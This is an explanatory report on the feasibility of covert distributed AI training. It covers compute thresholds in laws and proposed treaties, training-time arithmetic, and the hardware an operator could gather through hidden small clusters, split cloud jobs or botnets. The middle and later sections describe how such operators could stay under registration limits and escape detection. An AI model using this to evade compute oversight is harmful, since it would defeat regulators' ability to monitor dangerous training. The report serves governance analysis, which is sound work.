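# Feasibility of distributed illicit training of large AI models

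## What illicit distributed training is, and which thresholds it would have to pass

Illicit distributed training means training a large AI model on hardware in many places, either in secret from authorities who ought to know about it or on machines that belong to someone else. It worries people who work on AI policy because most plans for overseeing advanced AI assume that a large training run needs a large building. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power draw of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that nobody can hide a data centre of that kind because satellite images and the load on the power grid would reveal it.

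An operator who split the same work among small sites, or ran it on home computers without their owners' knowledge, would leave much fainter traces, but the run would be slower and the model usually worse. How serious the threat is depends largely on the size of these drawbacks.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text the model produces. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in text split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), the model predicts each next token, and the training software slightly adjusts all the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The long first phase, which uses a broad range of text, is called pre-training. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning and other methods,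 which have traditionally needed far less computation.

A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can do per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Speed is usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. A network of mixed hardware with the same total speed as ten H100s counts as ten H100-equivalents.

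People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, defines the FLOPs in American bills' training thresholds as "floating-point operations per second", although those thresholds are totals. The difference matters a lot to a covert operator, because a limit in FLOP applies to a training run however slowly it is carried out, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a set of chips even if they never train anything.

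A rule of thumb gives the total for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) are needed to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The rule can also be used to estimate the number of training tokens from the compute. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, only that fraction is counted.

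### Distributed and decentralised training

All frontier training is distributed in a technical sense, since no single chip could hold the model or finish the work. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed training" for runs that one entity coordinates across several distant sites. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, each of which was trained in more than one data centre. Companies do this mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised training" for runs on computing power that a community contributes, with no central entity in charge. One such effort produced INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect and its contributors trained on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. No project has yet fully eliminated central coordination, though some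 of the startups say they want to.

Both kinds use the same technique, data parallelism. Each site, or group of sites, holds a complete copy of the model (a replica), trains it on its own share of the data, and periodically combines its changes with those of the other replicas. In a data centre, this exchange happens constantly over very fast links. Newer algorithms let replicas train independently for longer, often cutting communication by a factor of up to 500, which is why home and office internet connections are worth considering.

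The distinction matters for governance because a regulator can question a company that trains across its own sites, fine it or order it to stop. A fully decentralised run might have nobody in that position. Covert training only partly fits this distinction. Someone who secretly owns a few hundred small clusters and trains across them is doing distributed training in the strict sense, because one party controls all the sites. A network of hijacked home computers looks like a community project from the outside, with thousands of machines and owners, but one person controls it and the owners have not consented. Rahman calls any run over separate sites distributed training, and that looser usage is more convenient for questions about secrecy.

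### The thresholds

A law might set a threshold in arithmetic operations because a developer can estimate the computation before training, and more computation has generally produced more capable models. Nobody can reliably tell in advance what a model will be able to do. Very large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using such a threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, and warns against treating it as a measure of danger.

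The only thresholds that would forbid training outright are in a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts it for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, as does Rahman.

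The draft would also require any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at their theoretical peak they would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10^24 FLOP. One cluster just under the limit is therefore of little use to a violator, but many of them working together could reach that total sooner. The draft counts chips in different places as a single cluster if someone networks them to work together, so distributed training on unregistered hardware is already a violation. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that this clause is hard to enforce, because an operator whose small cluster was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger one. MIRI has since added a limit on cluster memory.

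These are the main thresholds, in law and on paper, as they stand in December 2026:

| Training compute | Rule | Status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Approval and monitoring of the run |
| 10^23 FLOP | Same treaty, for fine-tuning an existing model | Proposal | Ban |
| 10^23 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the government |
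| 10^24 FLOP | Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Law | Safety evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | Law | Published safety protocols, incident reports |
| 10^26 FLOP | New York RAISE Act | Law | Incident reports within 72 hours, among other duties |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the government |
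| 10^26 FLOP | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill in Congress | Transparency reports, possible emergency orders |

The numbers are not fully comparable because there is no agreed way to count training computation. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU counts cumulatively, including computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so a model can exceed the EU threshold even if its pre-training alone does not.

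California's act carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects whistleblowers at AI companies, which could matter more than the fines when a run is secret. New York's definition of a frontier model starts at the same 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Californian and New York acts bind only model developers, as CSIS points out. Neither therefore requires a firm that rents out chips to report a customer whose jobs look like pieces of a larger run. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power, but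 the governor vetoed it.

The only federal training threshold ever in effect came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked when he returned to office. Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. It is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set the first deadlines under a separate nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

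Three bills before Congress are more ambitious. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities, or the inputs to development, may grow. These limits come closest to a control on training itself.

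The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three, and its sponsor has revised it since the summer. The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. But the bill is aimed at known companies, and its heavier routine duties apply only to firms with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A secret operator with no revenue would fall into the lowest tier and owe little beyond a transparency report on deploying the model and reports of serious incidents.

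### What makes a run illicit

Very few of these rules forbid training a model. In California, a developer may lawfully use more than 10^26 FLOP as long as it publishes and reports what the law requires. Under the laws of 2026, the violation is therefore failing to report, publish or evaluate. Someone who owned twenty small clusters and trained a 10^24 FLOP model across them today would break none of the threshold laws in the table. Under the MIRI treaty, the training run itself would be a violation, and so would leaving the clusters unregistered once they worked together.

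Using other people's computers to train a model without their consent is a crime in most countries, whether the run uses 10^18 FLOP or 10^26.

### Where current models stand

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used to train AI models, is the usual source of estimates when developers publish no figure. Rahman uses Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and the developers' own totals for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. The approximate numbers for the other two models come from Scher and colleagues.

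| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the proposed 10^24 ban |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 times |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 times |

All six would have been illegal under the treaty. Three pass the European threshold, and none reaches the Californian one. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, though, and the frontier has moved since. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that pace a leading model of December 2026 would have taken roughly 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. I would be wrong to lean on that figure

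 too heavily, since GPT-5 itself falls far below the trend: it came out almost two and a half years after GPT-4 and took only about three times the computation, where the trend predicts thirty times or more. The largest models of late 2026 have probably passed 10^26, by an unknown margin.

A fixed threshold also permits more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that holds, a training run of 10^24 FLOP a year from now will produce a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP today. They add that if the trend continues long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those.

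The legal thresholds count training operations regardless of how much they improve the model. Training across separate sites wastes some of these operations, so a covert run can pass 10^25 FLOP and still produce a model that a single data centre could have trained with considerably fewer.

### Two operators

Two very different operators could attempt such a run. One, which Rahman models, is a well-funded organisation with many small hidden clusters. It buys data-centre chips, keeps every node (a single site in the network) at or below 16 H100-equivalents, and links the nodes through consumer internet connections of 100 megabits per second. It has at most two years per model. Meanwhile, the authorities search for it by monitoring internet traffic and power use, studying satellite images and inspecting suspicious buildings. Rahman chose these conditions to be hard on the evader, and mostly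 assumed worse performance where the model extrapolates beyond published experiments. The findings of feasibility therefore carry more weight than they would under friendlier assumptions. In a cheaper variant of this approach, the operator buys no hardware and divides the run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a modest job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring and consider it much more feasible than it used to be, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

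The other operator controls a botnet, a network of hijacked home computers. This operator buys no chips, and a register of AI chips would not help find the machines. But home computers are slow compared with an H100, they have little memory, and their owners switch them off. The closest lawful precedent for their combined power is Folding@home, which runs scientific computations on volunteers' computers. At its peak it had about 280,000 graphics processors and passed 10^18 FLOP/s, nominally the speed of a thousand H100s. Kryś and colleagues caution that this raw speed does not translate directly into AI training, because the workload is very different, and they leave open how large a decentralised run could be.

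## Calculating training time from device count, throughput and utilisation

The time a network of computers needs to pass a training-compute threshold is the threshold divided by the network's useful speed. That speed is the product of five factors:

time = threshold ÷ (devices × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × availability × distributed efficiency)

Device count and peak speed give the hardware's theoretical capacity. Utilisation is the share of a device's peak speed used for training while it is working. Availability is the share of the day that the device is switched on, connected and usable. Distributed efficiency is the share of the computation that still improves the model after losses from training in separate places. The calculation gives training time in seconds, which can be divided by 86,400 to get days.

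Take a fleet of 100,000 home computers, each with a gaming graphics processor (GPU) that can do 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, about a tenth of an H100. Suppose that each machine is usable for 30% of the day and puts 30% of its peak speed into training during that time. Set distributed efficiency at 1 for now, which no real network achieves. The fleet's useful speed is then:

100,000 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s

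These computers have the same nominal throughput as 10,000 H100s, but in practice they do the work of about 2,250 H100s running day and night at 40% utilisation. At that rate, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days, 10^25 in about 129 days and 10^26 in about three and a half years. A single one of these computers would need about 35,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Assuming a distributed efficiency of 1 gives a roughly correct time for the fleet to cross the European threshold, 129 days, because wasted operations also count towards the threshold. The same assumption underestimates, possibly by a lot, the time needed to produce a model as good as one that a single data centre trains with 10^25 FLOP, since the efficiencies in Rahman's simulated runs range from about 0.8 down to 0.15.

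### Getting the factors right

The device count should include only working machines, which are fewer than the number installed even in a professional data centre. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes racks of 72 Nvidia chips that count as healthy when 64 are online, a shortfall of 11%. The gap could be far larger for hijacked home computers, because a published count may include every machine that connected in the past month. If 100,000 is instead the number of machines online at any one moment, it already reflects the hours when owners switch them off, and availability should be 1 to avoid counting those hours twice. The reference fleet would then reach 10^25 FLOP in 39 days.

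A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and sellers tend to advertise the fastest one. Chips typically calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Data sheets often double the figure again by assuming "sparsity", a pattern of zeros in the data that lets the chip skip half the work. Most training does not have this pattern. The hardware vendor OpenZeka lists Nvidia's B300 at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit work and 9 × 10^15 for sparse 8-bit work. Using the larger figure for a 16-bit run would give a quarter of the true training time.

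An estimate can use the 8-bit speed if the training run uses 8-bit arithmetic, and some feasibility estimates depend on doing so. Rahman's cheapest route past 10^24 FLOP is two nodes of 16 H100s each, running for 740 days. This result implies 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak. At the same utilisation of the 16-bit peak, the two nodes would deliver only about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP after distributed losses, and the operator would need about twice as many nodes. At either precision, each node stays under the proposed registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because that measure uses 16-bit speed.

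Utilisation is well below 100% everywhere because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Wojdyla's team reached 21.5% on a large model whose design requires heavy traffic between chips. Together AI, a cloud company, advertises 15,200 tokens per second when training a 70-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight Nvidia B200s. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this is 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 35% of the machine's 16-bit peak. Nvidia reports up to 1.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip for its GB200 on a standard training benchmark. The benchmark almost certainly used 8-bit arithmetic, because this figure is a plausible 44% of the chip's 8-bit peak but would be an implausible 87% of its 16-bit peak.

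A range of 20% to 45% therefore covers these data-centre results. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew by a factor of only about 1.1 a year in a sample of 22 models. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) uses a model of how data moves between GPUs to show that adding chips tends to lower utilisation. The 30% in the reference fleet assumes that a home computer does about as well as a professionally run cluster, which is generous if the model does not fit in the computer's memory.

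Availability is close to 100% for chips that an operator owns and houses properly. For home computers, it depends on their owners' habits. The assumed 30% is about seven hours a day, and 10% would be less than two and a half. Low availability also takes up staff time, which the formula leaves out. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls that his project started training an earlier, smaller model on cloud chips that the provider could take back at any moment. One full-time employee could not keep such a run going on "cobbled-together infrastructure", particularly once training became unstable, and the project eventually moved to a stable set of chips.

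### How much the answer can move

Training time is inversely proportional to every factor in the formula, so halving utilisation doubles the time. The table shows how long the reference fleet would need for 10^25 FLOP when one factor changes at a time, compared with 129 days at the reference values.

| Factor | Reference value | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 100,000 | 10,000: 3.5 years | 1,000,000: 13 days |
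| Peak speed per device | 10^14 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^13: 429 days | 3 × 10^14: 43 days |
| Utilisation | 30% | 10%: 386 days | 45%: 86 days |
| Availability | 30% | 10%: 386 days | 90%: 43 days |
| Distributed efficiency | 1 | 0.5: 257 days | None possible |

Errors in different factors multiply. Suppose an analyst knows the number of devices, their peak speed and their availability only to within a factor of three each. The run takes five days if all three are three times higher than assumed, and nine and a half years if all three are a third of what was assumed. The estimate can therefore be off by a factor of 27 in either direction, even though each input might look like a reasonable guess.

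Independent errors seldom all point the same way. If each factor of three is a 90% range and the errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the training time is a factor of about 6.7 each way (3 to the power √3), or from 19 days to 2.4 years. But the errors may well be related, since an analyst who counts dormant machines as active is also likely to believe the speed on the data sheet.

The range is also lopsided, because utilisation could be a third of the assumed 30% but could hardly be three times as high, and distributed efficiency, assumed to be 1, can only be lower. The estimate of 129 days is therefore nearer the optimistic end, unless the fleet is larger or faster than assumed.

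### Devices needed for a 100-day run

The same formula can give the number of devices for a chosen duration:

devices = threshold ÷ (time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × availability × distributed efficiency)

In 100 days, one of the reference fleet's computers does about 7.8 × 10^19 FLOP, while a data-centre H100 at 40% utilisation and 95% availability does about 3.3 × 10^21.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Home computers for a 100-day run | H100s for a 100-day run |
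|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 12,900 | 305 |
| 10^25 | 129,000 | 3,050 |
| 10^26 | 1.29 million | 30,500 |

The H100's peak speed is only ten times that of a home computer, but it replaces 42 of them because it runs nearly all day and at higher utilisation. The 42-to-1 ratio is more informative for judging a botnet than a comparison of peak speeds.

If distributed efficiency stays constant, reaching a given compute threshold takes a fixed number of device-days, about 12.9 million for 10^25 FLOP on these home computers. An operator could then use more machines for less time or fewer machines for longer. In practice, efficiency falls as the network grows, so doubling the number of machines cuts training time by less than half.

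### A check against a real run

Few developers publish enough detail to test the formula on a large training run, but Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, does. Its engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena and publish their logs during training. Their largest model, Marin 535B, has 535 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion of them for each token.

Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news report from just after the launch, gives the plan as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, in about three months. Eleven racks hold 792 chips, and each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s by Rahman's figures. With different readings of the specifications, the formula gives very different times:

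| Assumption | Predicted time |
|---|---|
| 792 chips at sparse 8-bit peak speed | 4 days |
| 792 chips at 8-bit peak speed | 9 days |
| 792 chips at 16-bit peak speed | 18 days |
| 792 chips, 21.5% utilisation | 82 days |
| 704 working chips, 21.5% utilisation | 92 days |

The last two lines agree well with the planned three months. The total of 704 chips is based on only 64 per rack, the number that Wojdyla's team could rely on.

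Pre-training of Marin 535B-A23B ended on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). That was nearly four weeks before the public target of 1 December in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026). The team's internal schedule was tighter, with about 80 days for training and 15 in reserve. The run launched in mid-August, so it took 80 days, give or take a week.

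For 18 trillion tokens and 23 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the announced total. The chips must therefore have averaged about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is 23% of the peak for 704 chips, or 21% for the 768 that Dial mentions (probably twelve racks of 64 working chips, one of which Huxiu didn't count). Both percentages are close to the measured 21.5%, even though the team changed how the chips shared the work partway through. The average includes any downtime, so there cannot have been much. Hall explains that the system recovers from hardware failures automatically.

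This is only a partial test, because the utilisation figure comes from the run itself. Someone who had guessed 40% beforehand would have predicted between 44 and 49 days. The arithmetic is reliable, but a forecast for hardware that nobody has yet used this way could easily be off by a factor of two because of utilisation alone.

By the same arithmetic, the reference fleet of gaming computers would be two and a half times as fast as Marin's racks and would finish the run in about 32 days. That result is a good reason to distrust a distributed efficiency of 1. Chips in one of Marin's racks can send data to each other at up to 900 gigabytes per second, about 70,000 times the speed of a 100-megabit home connection. Marin took roughly 390,000 training steps, averaging one every 18 seconds.

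Erdil and Besiroglu also considered gaming hardware. They simulated the largest training run that someone could have completed in three months on GTX 580s, the cards that researchers used for a famous image-recognition network in 2012. The result was 10^26 FLOP, using 16 million cards at a total price of about $5 billion. At their peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, the cards would have needed 46 days, so taking three months implies that they averaged about half their peak. Enough cheap, slow devices can therefore pass even the Californian threshold. But Erdil and Besiroglu assumed ideal conditions and network links dozens of times faster than home internet.

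### The longest run worth doing

Given enough time, a small fleet could pass any threshold. But hardware and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later with better ones may overtake a run already under way. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to derive a formula for the run length beyond which a developer would do better to wait and start later.

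The computing speed that a dollar buys grows continuously at a rate g per year. If a developer with a fixed budget buys hardware L years before a deadline and uses it until then, the total computation is proportional to L × e^(−gL). A longer run increases L but reduces e^(−gL), because the hardware is older. Setting the derivative to zero shows that total computation is greatest when L = 1 ÷ g.

The reasoning also works without calculus. Waiting one more day makes the hardware faster by a fraction g ÷ 365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1 ÷ (365 × L). As long as L is greater than 1 ÷ g, the gain is larger than the loss and the developer should wait. Better algorithms and growing budgets reward waiting in the same way. Their effects multiply, so their growth rates add:

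T = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)

Here T is the longest run worth doing, in years, and the rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. A threefold improvement per year is a rate of ln 3 = 1.10, not 3 or 2. Rahman takes current growth to be 1.37 times a year for hardware per dollar, 3 times for algorithms and 3.5 times for spending. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67, so T is 1/2.67 = 0.375 years, or about four and a half months. Using the yearly increases instead (0.37, 2 and 2.5) would wrongly give two and a half months.

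Rahman also estimates T for a world that strictly regulates AI, with yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which gives a T of 2.03 years, or 740 days. Rahman bases the two-year limit in the simulations on this estimate.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI puts it at a factor of 3 a year, with a range from 2 to 6. The table shows how T changes with this and other inputs.

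| Scenario | Hardware, per year | Software, per year | Spending, per year | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 rates | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Rahman, current growth | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Slower software | 1.37× | 2× | 3.5× | 5.3 months |
| Faster software | 1.37× | 6× | 3.5× | 3.6 months |
| Very fast software | 1.37× | 10× | 3.5× | 3.1 months |
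| Epoch AI, ignoring spending | 1.35× | 3× | not counted | 8.6 months |
| Rahman, strict regulation | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 24 months (740 days) |
| Strict, but software unaffected | 1.06× | 3× | 1.03× | 10 months |
| Strict, with software at a standstill | 1.06× | 1× | 1.03× | 11 years |

At present, T does not depend much on the estimated rate of software progress. Even tenfold yearly progress, which nobody has established as a general rate, would shorten T only from 4.5 to 3.1 months. Some developers may be well ahead of the average. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, describes a training recipe over ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. Magic developed the recipe over an unspecified period, so the gain is hard to convert to a yearly rate. If it took two years, a tenfold gain would be 3.2 times a year, close to Epoch's central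 estimate.

Newer spending estimates change T even less. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of large training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would make T 5.2 months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total compute spending in November 2026 was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 a year at OpenAI. If training budgets grow at those rates, T is between 4.3 and 4.8 months.

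Under strict regulation, by contrast, software supplies more than four-fifths of the sum, so the 740-day figure depends mainly on the guess of 50% a year for software progress. If a treaty stopped chip production but failed to slow research, T would stay at about ten months. Suppressing research almost completely would make runs of many years worthwhile, since a covert operator would have little reason to wait for something better.

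#### How far the limit applies to covert operators

T is an economic limit and applies only to an operator who behaves as the model assumes. An operator who can add hardware during the run has less reason to wait for a larger budget, because they can spend new money without restarting the run. In a May 2026 update, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a T of 10.2 months for this case with their original growth rates, compared with 6.5 months for a run that keeps its first hardware. The longer figure suits an operator with many small clusters, who can connect a new one whenever funds allow. A botnet operator buys no hardware, so the main reason to wait is better software. If software improves threefold each year, T is about eleven months.

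Renting, by contrast, favours short runs. Chips get cheaper over time and a rented run can use many at once, so Sevilla and colleagues expect a customer to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a large number. An operator who splits a run among several cloud providers would have the same incentive, although a short run on thousands of chips might attract more attention than a slow one on a few.

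Some critics doubt that anyone plans this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 critique by participants in a mentorship programme with Epoch, reports that researchers associated with the open-source group EleutherAI gave little thought to delaying runs for better hardware. It calls the original model flawed but finds its upper bounds plausible. A reader of the forum version of *The longest training run* objected that developers save their progress regularly and can resume with improved methods, so a long run need not keep the methods it started with.

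Marin supports both sides to some extent. Its team changed methods partway through, as the reader's objection would predict. But before the launch, Dial and colleagues faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Every week they asked whether they would have a better model by December if they started at once or spent another week raising utilisation. With 80 days left, a week's delay is worthwhile only if it makes the remaining training about 10% faster.

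Commercial training runs have so far stayed within the limit. Arcee AI pre-trained its Trinity Large model in 33 days, and Marin took about 80. But Epoch found that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects it to reach nine months around 2027.

The reference fleet could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run well within any of these limits. A 10^25 FLOP run would take 129 days, just under the limit of four and a half months at current growth. A 10^26 FLOP run would take three and a half years, which is too long even under strict regulation. To finish it in 740 days, the operator would need about 174,000 of the same computers, and to finish it in four and a half months, about 940,000, again assuming no losses from distributing the training.

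A covert operator also has a reason to stop sooner than T, since every extra month gives inspectors and informants another chance to detect the training. Rahman accepts this and argues that configurations in the simulations would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months. That can be true only of the larger configurations, because the cheapest one for each threshold barely reaches it in 740 days and would do a quarter of the computation in six months. To reach the threshold in that time, the operator would have to buy at least four times as many nodes and hide each one at a separate site.

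## How much hardware an illicit operator could gather

To reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, an operator would need about 129,000 of the reference fleet's gaming computers or 3,050 H100s, even if spreading the training across separate places didn't slow it down. Criminals have hijacked far more than 129,000 devices at a time, but most of those devices are nearly useless for training. The H100s would be a tiny part of the world's supply of AI chips, though someone would have to buy, divert or smuggle them.

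### Botnets of household devices

The largest botnets of recent years consist mainly of cheap electronics. Google estimates that the BADBOX 2.0 botnet has over 10 million devices, all running uncertified versions of Android. The network had only 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023, according to Jacobs in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*. In March 2026, police in three countries acted against four botnets at once. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives their combined size as more than three million devices, mostly electronics such as video recorders, webcams and routers.

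In July of that year, Google also acted against NetNut, a network of at least 2 million devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes (Google, 2026). In November it helped dismantle XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes that left the factory with malware installed (Krebs on Security, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, 2026).

Adding these totals would count some devices twice. Google found links between NetNut and BADBOX 2.0, and observed that operators buy capacity from competitors when they lose part of their own network. It also says the size of such networks is extremely hard to estimate.

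Criminals use these devices to flood websites with traffic, to fake clicks on advertisements, or to rent out the owner's internet address to people who want to hide their own. These uses need an internet connection but hardly any computing power, so a television box works as well as a gaming computer. It is much worse for training, because the graphics processor in a cheap box manages perhaps 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which is a generous guess. That is 1/2,000 of the speed of a computer in the reference fleet, so all 10 million BADBOX devices together would add as much peak speed as 5,000 gaming computers.

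Hijacked television boxes, routers and cameras would add almost nothing in practice. A television box typically has a few gigabytes of memory at most, some of which its operating system needs, and routers and cameras have less. Jacobs reports that newer botnets use devices with considerably more processing power than earlier ones, and that the network company Nokia has identified a botnet called ResHydra with tens of millions of machines. Even so, thirty million television boxes would have a combined peak speed equal to that of only 1,500 H100s.

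### Botnets of personal computers

Hijacked PCs are a more serious resource because some of them contain gaming graphics cards. The director of the FBI called the 911 S5 botnet probably the largest ever. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes "millions of residential Windows computers", which the accused allegedly gathered between 2014 and July 2022.

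News reports usually gave a more striking figure for 911 S5, the 19 million internet (IP) addresses associated with it. Internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, and a laptop gets a different one at home, at work and in a café, so a single computer can easily account for dozens over eight years.

Counts of IP addresses over short periods can be too low, since all the computers in a household or office may share one address. Microsoft logged nearly 1.3 million addresses in one week from computers infected with Citadel, a botnet it had disrupted in 2013. When it combined the addresses with a second identifier, it found more than 1.9 million computers. ITPro's *Task force silences massive Andromeda botnet* gives a figure of about 2 million addresses in 48 hours for another botnet, which is probably much closer to the number of active machines than a total collected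 over years would be.

Counts of a botnet's size can differ widely, as they do for Sality, which authorities disrupted on 31 August 2026 after more than two decades. According to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*, investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to it over its lifetime, but its operator had access to at most a million machines at its peak. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that the botnet was delivering malware to just over 15,000 machines by the time of the takedown. Gridinsoft's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* attributes a higher figure to CrowdStrike, more than 33,000, but that is still only about 3% of the peak and 0.3% of the addresses.

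If 911 S5 had the same ratio of addresses to machines as Sality, its 19 million addresses would correspond to about 1.7 million computers at its peak. The ratio could well differ for a botnet that lasted eight years instead of twenty-three, but the result is consistent with the official figure of "millions" over the whole period. Two million is therefore a reasonable, perhaps generous, estimate of how many computers 911 S5 controlled at one time.

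#### How many have a useful graphics card

Nobody publishes data on which graphics cards infected computers have. The best public data on consumer hardware come from Valve's monthly survey of users of Steam, its online game store. In the 2025 surveys, roughly two-thirds of participants had a card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. The most common cards were mid-range Nvidia models such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, which can do about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 16-bit training. Only expensive cards reach the 10^14 FLOP/s of the reference fleet.

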